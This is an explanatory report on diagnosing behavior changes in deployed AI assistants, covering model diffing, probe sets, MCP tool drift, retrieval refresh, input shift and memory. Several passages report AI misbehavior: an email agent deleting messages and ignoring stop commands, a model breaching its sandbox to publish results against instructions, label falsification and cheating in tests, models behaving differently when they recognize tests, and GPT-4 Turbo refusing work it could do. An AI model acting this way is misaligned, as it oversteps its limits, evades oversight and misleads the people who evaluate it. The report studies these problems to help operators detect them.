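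Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, took a more direct route and learned features from the differences between two models' activations. An even simpler method skips the features. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes feeding 10,000 random web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning and averaging the difference at each of the first five tokens:

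δ_j = average over all texts of (new activation at token j − old activation at token j).

The average difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. If the training had no general effect, the differences would largely cancel out. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

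The 33 models in that study had each learned something narrow. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the trace. A developer's regular update usually draws on a broad mix of data, so the method seems better suited to checking a specialized model than to explaining why a general assistant has changed.

Other researchers work from the model's weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a way to monitor fine-tuned models using their weight differences, without access to the training data. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) sets the broader task of answering, in plain language, any question about how a model and its fine-tuned version differ. Researchers can test such methods by making a known change to a model and measuring how often a method identifies it. With real updates, they rarely have a known answer to check an explanation against.

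It isn't clear yet that looking inside a model is worth the trouble. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on internal features with an improved version of a much simpler one, in which a language model describes how two models' behavior differs. The simple method did about as well, and the differences it found were usually more general. It is probably the better place to start, especially for customers, who have no access to a closed model's weights. The method requires answers from both versions, so customers have to collect the old model's answers before the provider retires it.

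## How can one tell that the users, the tools or the connected data changed?

If the weights, prompts and serving software haven't changed, the cause may be outside the system. The shop's engineers can narrow down the cause by running the same probe set in two ways and comparing both results with live traffic.

Each probe is a customer's question. For the stored version of the test, the engineers save what the assistant looked up when they built the set, such as order records and passages from the retrieval index, and give it the same copies every time. In the live version, the assistant gets the same questions but searches the current index and calls the real tools. The engineers also grade a random sample of customer conversations by the same rules. They then compare each of the three results with earlier results of the same kind.

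| What has changed | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Stored probes, and usually live probes and traffic too | The configuration |
| Live probes and traffic, but not stored probes | Tools or connected data |
| Traffic only | The users |

Stored probes exclude the environment, so a change in their results must come from the configuration or the measurement. Regrading some old answers can show whether the grader caused the change. If an updated assistant makes a tool call that the old one never made, there is no saved result for it, and the engineers should record this as a configuration change rather than just discard the probe.

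The results also show roughly how much each source contributed to the change. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 4% to 5% on stored probes, from 4% to 7% on live probes, and from 4% to 8% in traffic. The configuration accounts for about 1 percentage point of the rise in traffic, tools and data for about 2, and users for about 1. With 500 probes, a rate of 7% can have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the engineers would want several runs before relying on a 2-point difference.

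### When the table misleads

A change that appears only in traffic is the weakest of these clues, because any problem the probes miss would look the same. Suppose a bad memo in the index affects only questions about a product recall, which make up 1% of traffic. If the engineers picked 100 probes at random from past traffic, there is a 37% chance that none concerns a recall. The live probes would then look normal, and the engineers would wrongly suspect that the users had changed.

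Timing can cause the same mistake. If the order database rejects lookups only at busy hours, probes that run at 3 a.m. will never fail. Running the probes at random times of day is an easy fix.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the coverage of test calls matters. The method records a trusted tool's responses to a bank of test calls, then later sends a random selection of those calls and compares the responses. The researchers replaced ten tools with versions that behaved differently. Some of the test calls could reveal the difference for eight of them, and a check with 32 calls wrongly accepted those replacements only 0.6% of the time. No call in the bank triggered the changed behavior of the other two, so they passed every time, and more calls from the same bank would not have helped.

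Two changes can also cancel out. If an update lowers the refusal rate by 2 points in the same week that a failing lookup service raises it by 2, the rate on the live probes stays the same. The stored probes would show the drop, which is a good reason to run both versions even when the live results look stable.

### Tools that change after approval

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called a server offers the tools and sends the agent a description of each one. The model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to use and how, so they work like extra lines in its prompt. A third party usually writes the descriptions and can change them after the user has approved the tool.

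*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, explains why users tend not to notice when a tool's definition changes. The program that connects the agent to the tool typically doesn't recheck the full definition after approval, so if the tool's name stays the same, the user isn't asked to consent again. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, reported that these programs still did not alert users to changed definitions.

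Such changes are common, though most are probably harmless. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed the description, software packages or network address they advertised. In 40.6%, at least one change altered what an entry meant or where it pointed while every identifier stayed the same. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but notes that neither the registry nor the user's program can tell a routine move from a takeover.

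Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, with the description text changing in just 3.3%. Kraishan's 51.1% is higher partly because it leaves out servers with a single version, which had no earlier version to differ from. Including them lowers the share to 21%, close to the 19% that Bharti found over the full 89 days, although the two studies cover different periods and fields.

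Bharti also shows that extrapolating from a daily rate can overestimate this kind of drift, because changes are concentrated in a few servers. The busiest 5% of servers made 61% of the changes, and about three quarters never changed. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each change had hit a random entry, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%, would have changed within 30 days, which is three times the real figure.

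Bharti recommends storing a hash of each server's description, rechecking the server whenever the hash changes, and going through the whole catalog from time to time. Rechecking just the 5% of servers that had changed most often would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of those had never changed their description before.

Both studies cover what the registry lists, but the registry does not store the tool definitions that the model reads, so the shop has to hash the definitions its own agent receives. Hashing would still miss a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. *ProbeID*, by Chen and colleagues, also tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks, keeping each server's version fixed. Seven tools still changed their responses, three of them after a reinstall of the same version. Fixing the version presumably doesn't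 prevent changes in other software that a tool depends on or in an online service that it calls.

The agent's success rate may not reveal such a problem. In another of their experiments, corrupted tool results reached an agent in 15 of 16 tasks. Checking the tools first reduced this to 9, but the agent completed as many tasks either way. An operator who suspects a tool should therefore check the results it returned as well as the task's outcome.

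*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills (reusable procedures that an agent can load), notes that a skill may fail after a tool or data format changes, even if nobody has edited the skill. It adds that current systems largely lack ways to detect such drift before it causes trouble.

### Refreshed indexes and changing web pages

When the shop refreshes its retrieval index, the engineers can start by comparing the passages that each probe retrieves before and after the refresh. If answers changed only where the passages did, the index is the likely cause, and restoring last week's copy can confirm it. They should compare the whole list of passages, because a new document can make answers worse even if the old documents haven't changed. If the assistant reads only the five best matches, a new memo that ranks third will push out the former fifth passage, which may have contained the answer.

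A change in the search software can also affect which passages the assistant gets. Running the old software on the new index, and the new software on the old index, separates the effect of the software from the effect of the index.

An index that nobody has refreshed can also cause errors. *ChurnBench* (2026) studies this by fixing the date of an agent's stored data and the later date on which the agent has to answer questions. The facts don't change during a run, which makes the test less realistic but exactly repeatable. *ChurnBench* concludes that stale answers depend more on the refresh schedule than on the age of the stored copy.

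Web pages change at very different rates. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes fetching the top search results for about 8,000 questions, then fetching them again up to a week later. For most types of question, the estimated time for half the pages to change ranged from 3 hours to 22 days. These estimates are probably rough, since 477 pages had changed after one hour and only 1,195 after a week, which suggests that some pages change constantly and others hardly ever, as in the MCP registry. The counts include any edit to a page's main text, however trivial.

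The results of the shop's stored and live probes will therefore slowly diverge even if nothing goes wrong. The difference matters only if it appears suddenly or the live answers get worse.

An assistant that searches the web can change its answer because of a single post. According to xAI's July 2025 statement on Grok 4, which Willison quotes, when users asked the model what it thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said about it and tried to align itself with that. A new post by Musk could therefore have altered Grok's answer even if xAI had changed nothing.

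### A mailbox that was too large

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It had done this well on a small test inbox. She reported that on her real inbox it started deleting messages on its own and ignored several commands to stop. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her as saying that she had to run to her computer to stop it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails.

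According to Yue, whom Willison quotes, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process. In compaction, the harness condenses a long history so that the model can keep working.

If she is right, the agent deleted emails because there was too much new data, not because anything in the data told it to. The volume exposed a weakness in the harness that the small inbox had never triggered. Blaming only the data or only the harness would be misleading, because the failure needed both. Live probes would also have missed it if they had used a tidy test account, as most probably would.

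Leftover instructions to "be proactive" may also have caused the failure. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that she had earlier deleted all such instructions she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed some. A fairly simple test could help separate the two explanations: fill a copy of the test inbox with harmless messages until compaction happens, both with and without the instructions. If the agent fails to wait in both cases, leftover instructions were not necessary for the failure.

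### Benchmarks on the live web

Tests of web agents on real websites have the same problem. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a suitable bag for under $75. An AI grader checked the agents' claims against the current versions of the web pages they cited. When the researchers regraded one fixed set of outputs, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30 days.

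The agents can't have caused this drop, because their outputs were already finished. Random variation in the grader is also an unlikely cause, since five gradings of another fixed set of outputs stayed within 0.8 points of each other. If the grader had become stricter over the month, new runs should have scored lower too, but the researchers ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, graded each run promptly, and found no systematic decline. The scores probably dropped because prices, availability and other details on the cited pages had changed.

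On the live web, old answers can lose points even if the grader hasn't changed, because the pages they cite may have. This complicates the usual advice to regrade old answers when a grader is under suspicion. The team can solve this by saving each cited page as the agent found it, along with the answer, and regrading against that copy.

Sometimes a task stops making sense. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 12% of sampled tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark had expired within a year. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that results on live sites depend on the tester's location, the time of day and temporary server changes. Two teams could therefore get different scores for the same agent in the same week.

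Some benchmarks avoid this by controlling the websites. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on past versions of sites, partly because waiting for real sites to change meaningfully takes too long. *WebPageBench* (2026) uses its own web pages, which record what the agent does, and testers can vary the page design, the model or the harness while holding the other two fixed. Controlled sites make it much easier to find the cause of a change, but they can't show whether an agent still works on today's web, so it makes sense to test on live sites too.

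### Measuring a change in what people ask

To find out whether the users have changed, the shop's engineers can train a classifier to tell last month's requests from this month's. They take 2,000 requests from each month, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. If the requests haven't changed, it will do no better than chance, about 50% right, with a standard error of 1.1 points. A score of 54% would be good evidence of an input shift.

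The best score that any classifier could reach depends on how much the mix has changed:

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ · Σ |p_new(x) − p_old(x)|, summed over all inputs x.

When health questions grew from 10% to 30% of the shop's traffic, ordinary questions fell from 90% to 70%. The sizes of these two changes add up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the best possible accuracy is 60%.

The classifier can also provide the weights for old requests. If the old and new samples are the same size, and the classifier gives a request x a probability c(x) of coming from the new month, then c(x) / (1 − c(x)) estimates the weight p_new(x) / p_old(x). An ideal classifier would give a health question a 75% chance of coming from the new month, so its weight would be 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, the same as the shop got earlier by counting.

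A classifier trained to tell older requests from newer ones can use any difference between them. Order numbers rise over time and customers mention holidays, so the classifier might score 90% without any change that matters. The engineers should remove such clues, read the requests it classified most confidently, and check how well it can separate requests from two earlier months.

They can also run the kernel test described earlier on requests instead of answers, comparing the points that an embedding model assigns to the requests. A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between two points and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The test needs no training, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of requests. With 10,000 requests from each month, there are about 200 million pairs.

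Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared detectors of this kind on two collections of small images. They made changes such as adding noise, rotating the images or leaving out most examples of one category, and counted how often each detector flagged the change.

| Detector | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
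| Best kernel test, on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Comparing the outputs of an existing image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The trained classifier did badly with few examples because it had to learn the difference from them. An existing classifier doesn't have this problem. The shop's nearest equivalent might be a program that already sorts messages by topic, in which case the engineers could compare how often it assigns each topic. Small shifts were also much harder to detect than large ones. With 10,000 images, the best method detected all of the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. These are old results on images, and detectors that use modern text embeddings may well do better, so the percentages are at most a rough guide for the shop.

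### Why a detected shift may be harmless

With enough data, a detector will find some difference between almost any two months. Whether that difference matters depends on the failure rates, because the input effect is the sum of each input type's change in share times its old failure rate. If delivery questions grow from 20% to 60% of traffic but fail as often as the questions they replace, the input effect is zero, even though any detector would flag the change.

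Rabanser and colleagues found real examples of shifts that seemed harmless. In one, a classifier had learned to recognize objects from photographs taken on one side, and the new photographs showed the other side. The detectors easily picked up the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The researchers even found an apparently harmless shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right.

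They suggest checking for harm by labeling the examples that the detector is most confident are new and measuring the system's accuracy on those. For the shop, engineers would grade the assistant's answers to perhaps 100 of the most unusual new requests. If the assistant handles them well, the shift is probably harmless. If it does badly, the engineers still need a random sample to estimate the overall damage, because the most unusual requests don't represent all requests.

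The size of a shift can be a poor guide to harm in text as well. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* uses a similarity score called MAUVE. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different groups of users scored 0.61, so the shift over time was slightly larger. The paper then compares small models trained on one set of prompts with models trained on the kind of prompts used in the test.

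| Type of shift | Average similarity (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The shift between user groups caused far larger losses than the slightly larger shift over time. Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design, because both models in the comparison over time trained on data from the same early months, while the models in the other comparisons trained on separate groups or regions. Still, the shifts between user groups and between regions caused almost the same losses despite very different similarity scores. An operator would therefore be unwise to set an alarm at a fixed similarity level and assume that everything above it is safe.

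### Sorting conversations by topic

A detector can show that requests have changed without giving engineers a useful description of the change. Reading thousands of conversations would help, but would be slow and invade users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to avoid both problems.

Clio uses a language model to summarize each conversation, for example by naming the task, while leaving out private details. It embeds the summaries and clusters similar ones. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories. To protect privacy, Clio drops clusters that come from too few people, and another model removes any whose description still contains private information. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for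 guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The shop could use the same approach to see which topics have grown. Displaying each topic's failure rate next to its share of traffic would be even more useful, since a growing topic with a high failure rate is the most urgent. Tamkin and colleagues mention that analysts can color Clio's map by the share of refusals, which would serve this purpose. They also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after Anthropic's October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections.

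The clusters themselves can change from month to month. If the shop sorts March and April separately, "returns" may be one topic in March and three in April, and a decline in the original topic won't show that fewer customers are asking about returns. Sorting both months together avoids this, as does keeping the same summarizing model. However, Anthropic planned to keep moving Clio to its latest models because they would probably do the job better. A team that upgrades should also run the new version on some old conversations.

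Clio is also poor at finding rare events, because it only looks for patterns across many conversations. A single dangerous request won't form a cluster, even though it may be enough to bring out behavior that nobody has seen before. Clio's summaries may also be unsafe to publish, because *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents ways to extract private information from summaries of this kind.

### Users who adapt to a new release

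Users sometimes change because the system did. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied this in an experiment with 1,893 people. They randomly assigned each person one of two image generators, DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Each person saw a picture and had at least ten tries to reproduce it, without knowing which generator they had.

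People using DALL-E 3 copied the target picture more closely than people using DALL-E 2. Their prompts were also 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over successive tries. An input-shift detector would have flagged this within a single session, which typically lasted 22 minutes. To separate the model's effect from that of the prompts, the researchers replayed each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the gain in similarity to the target picture, compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

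| | Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | Prompts by DALL-E 3 users |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0020 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of the total gain to the better model and half to the better prompts. That split assumes the model changes first. The new prompts barely helped with the old model, and that small difference could easily be chance. If we separate out the interaction, as in the shop's example, the model alone contributed 0.0084, the prompts alone 0.0020, and the combination another 0.0060. So the longer prompts helped mainly because DALL-E 3 could use the extra detail.

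Fixed probe sets can miss the effects of people using a new model differently. A set of prompts from DALL-E 2 users would have shown only about half of the improvement that people got from DALL-E 3. A fixed set could also miss new problems, since people may use a better model for things they never tried before. After a release, engineers should therefore keep the old probes for comparison and add new ones from recent traffic.

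The harness can interfere with this adaptation. A third group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them, which eliminated 58% of the gain. The rewriting often added details that the user hadn't asked for. A shop that saw a similarly disappointing result after an upgrade might blame the new model, even though the rewriting of its customers' prompts caused part of the problem.

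Engineers often can't tell from ordinary logs whether a release changed the users or whether they would have changed anyway. If the shop randomly assigns customers to the old or new version, it can train the classifier to tell the two groups' requests apart, instead of last month's from this month's. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the release. The engineers should leave out each customer's first message, because customers write it before seeing what the new version can do, and including it would make the shift look smaller.

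## Can an unchanged model begin to misbehave?

Sometimes an assistant does something it never did in testing, even though its weights have the same hash as last month and the prompt and serving software are the same. This can happen because the weights fix the probability of every answer to every input, including inputs that nobody has sent yet.

Suppose the shop's assistant always mistakes one courier's reference numbers for order numbers, so when a customer pastes in an email from that courier, the assistant shows them somebody else's order. Only 1 request in 100,000 contains such an email, so with a million requests a month there are about 10 failures, and perhaps nobody reports them. Then the courier starts advising people to forward its emails to the shop, and the share grows to 1 in 100. The shop now has 10,000 failures a month, even though the system hasn't changed. An input-shift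 detector might detect the extra emails, but not that the assistant mishandles them.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Before launch, the shop had sent the assistant 3,000 test requests and found no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of that result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. At q = 0.1% this is about 5%, so the shop could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

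The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. If the shop drew its test requests at random from the old traffic, there was a 97% chance that none of them contained the courier's email. At the time of the test, the true failure rate was 0.001%, well below the limit. It is now 1%, ten times the limit, even though the shop's statistics were correct.

It helps to calculate the limit separately for each kind of input. If 30 of the 3,000 requests contained a pasted document and all 30 went well, the limit for pasted documents is about 10%, not 0.1%. If such requests grew to half of the traffic, the overall failure rate could be nearly 5% even though there were no failures in the test.

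OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives an example. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labeling data. When the prompt explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts the 95% upper limit on its falsification rate at 0.015% by the rule of three. Without the explanation, the same model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about 11 times that limit.

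Even if a predicted limit on the rate of misbehavior holds, it may not be reassuring for a popular service. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would appear in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT responses, and they found none that common when they audited live traffic. A behavior just below that threshold would still occur almost 30 times in every million responses.

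Chance adds to the problem, because a model may give a dangerous answer to a given request only once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sends the request once will almost certainly see a safe answer, but a million users who send it once each will get about 100 dangerous ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study each request's probability of producing the unwanted behavior. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of requests, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Such a forecast would presumably still miss the courier's emails if the sample contained nothing like them.

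### A fault that appears when reasoning is off

A setting, such as whether the model reasons before answering, can also determine whether a behavior appears. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether it would accept being shut down. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even if three quarters of its training advice had been harmful, and the damage showed only when that share was 90%.

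With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide the damage about half as well as real reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Kaplan caused the damage deliberately and tested only two small models, one of which can't reason before answering, so the result may not carry over to larger systems. Still, an operator might cause similar damage by shortening or disabling reasoning to save money, and the provider would truthfully report that the weights had not changed.

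The format of a task can have a similar effect. Kaplan cites a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that had used such a model only for chat could first see the misbehavior when it connected the model to tools.

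### Did GPT-4 Turbo slow down for December?

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's new GPT-4 Turbo model, had become lazy, giving short answers or refusing work that it could do. Fortune (2024) describes a case in which the chatbot told a user that it couldn't browse the internet, then changed its answer when the user typed "yes you can". OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model.

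Some users then suggested that the date was the cause. The model's system prompt included the current date, and the model had learned from text written by people, who tend to work less in December. If this were true, the model's behavior would change with the seasons even if nothing changed except the date in its prompt, which updates automatically.

Rob Lynch tested the idea through OpenAI's API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one dated May and the other December, and collected 477 answers for each. Willison quotes average lengths of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, apparently in characters. A t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gave a p-value below one in four million.

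Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that a t-test assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble reproducing the original result, but TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* says others had reproduced it independently.

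Arawjo's objection probably doesn't invalidate the result. With 477 answers per month, the average length should be roughly normally distributed even if the individual lengths aren't, unless a few answers are enormously long. A small replication that finds no difference is also weak evidence against the effect. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a replication would need about 140 answers per month for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 212 characters. With 50 per month, the chance would be about 40%.

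A bigger weakness is that Lynch tested only one task and two months. His 954 answers are good evidence about that task, but they can't show whether the date affects other requests or whether December differs from other months, such as November. The 5% difference is also too small to explain outright refusals. A better experiment would use many tasks and all twelve months.

The hypothesis remains unproven, as does every other explanation of the complaints. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, but his statement doesn't identify the cause. Some probes should still use the current date, because a stored probe that always contains the date it was written can't detect whether the date affects a model's behavior.

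### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged a better-supported example in August 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) warned that the company's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. The weights stay the same throughout, but the input gets longer because the model normally receives the earlier messages again each time it answers. Its 200th reply therefore responds to a far longer text than its first, and a test made up of short exchanges doesn't include texts of that length.

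Longer conversations are more likely to include a failure even if every reply is equally safe. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, 2% of conversations with 20 replies will include a harmful one, as will 18% of those with 200. If the chance rises to 1% after the 100th reply, 67% of conversations with 200 replies will include a harmful one. A tester who only had conversations with 20 replies would see 2% in both cases. Testers need to report the failure rate at each stage of a conversation to show whether safeguards weaken.

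OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. This suggests progress, but the figure comes from deliberately hard cases, and the model could still fail in up to one in 20 of them. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still listed very long interactions among the blind spots of the company's automated behavior tests. It warns that it may take many turns to talk a model into misbehaving.

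Outsiders have trouble telling this effect apart from an update. Kaplan describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. But they used an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a new version, so the weights may well have changed.

Agents that work for hours have similar problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, blocked them. This one spent an hour finding a hole in it and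 then published its work. A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the breach. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

### Models that recognize tests

A model can also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Such a model may appear to get worse on the day of its release, when ordinary requests replace the test questions.

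Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognize. They showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work, each in a fresh conversation, and asked whether the record came from a test or real use. A separate monitor checked how often the model had mentioned in its original reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
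|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 could identify practically every test, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also mistook some real conversations for tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. But during tests for reward hacking, it rarely mentioned being tested, although it could recognize all of those tests when asked. A model's ability to recognize tests is therefore a poor measure of how often it thinks about being tested while working. Replayed conversations look much more like real use than ordinary tests do, which is a strong argument for replay.

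Other developers and testers have published comparable figures, though each measures something slightly different. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the system card passage quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often said it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort mentioned and 41.1% at the second-highest, where GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

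Anthropic also looks for unstated awareness of being tested, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the tool linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes the company for not reporting whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

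Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally treated a situation as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In other cases it recognized a test, didn't mention it and behaved well. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

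The clearest sign of an effect is that, in one experiment, adding a line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. peralice also ran the model on a larger set of tasks designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and its general tendency to lie and overclaim seemed similar to Opus 5.5's. Some of its apparent honesty may therefore be limited to situations that look like traps, though one ordinary task is very little evidence.

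If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a small difference in wording between test questions and real requests can hide a large difference in behavior. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 5% of all others. If it treats 99% of test questions as tests, the measured rate is 1.04%. If it treats 5% of real requests as tests, the real rate is 4.8%. Running 100 times as many of the same tests would only make the estimate of 1.04% more precise.

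### Agents that keep notes

Many agents write notes to themselves or store facts about their users to use in later conversations. If m is the contents of this memory, the system gives answer y to question x with probability p(y|x, m). Each conversation may change m, so the same question can get a different answer on Friday than it did on Monday, even though the weights and system prompt are the same.

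For example, a manager might tell the shop's AI assistant to accept one customer's late return. The assistant saves a note in its memory that late returns are fine, then accepts them from everyone. A probe that starts with an empty memory will never reveal this. The engineers should run each probe twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the current one. If only the second run fails, they can remove half of the notes at a time to find the one responsible.

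The risk can grow even if the mix of requests stays the same. If 1 conversation in 1,000 leaves a harmful note and the assistant has 200 conversations a day, a one-day trial has an 82% chance of producing no harmful notes. After 30 days, the expected number is six. Deleting old notes or reviewing new ones would keep that number down.

Providers also use stored information for safety. OpenAI has a safeguard called "safety context" that combines warning signs from several conversations, and the company trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who send the same message may therefore get different answers by design. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations also makes it harder for OpenAI to apply safeguards consistently.

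An agent's memory belongs partly to the system and partly to the environment. The harness stores it and the model writes it, but users and tools supply much of its content. For an investigation, the simplest solution is to treat the memory as part of the configuration and save a copy, or at least a hash, with each answer. Ten copies of an agent that have each worked in a different shop for a month then count as ten different systems, since they may behave differently.

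### Did the environment change, or were the tests too narrow?

After the courier's emails cause 10,000 failures, the model's developer can point out that the model has not changed since the shop chose it. On this reading, the environment exposed a flaw when the courier changed its advice and the shop let a new, untested kind of input reach the assistant. The shop would be mainly responsible, and it can fix the problem quickly by removing the courier's reference numbers before the model reads the message.

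The shop can reply that the assistant failed on these emails from the beginning. On this reading, the tests described only the system's behavior on the requests that somebody tried. Whoever claimed a failure rate below 0.1% should have limited the claim to requests like last year's. Removing one courier's numbers isn't enough, since the assistant may make the same mistake with other couriers, invoices or bank statements. The developer needs to test many kinds of pasted document and perhaps retrain the model. Rolling back won't help, because every earlier version had the same fault.

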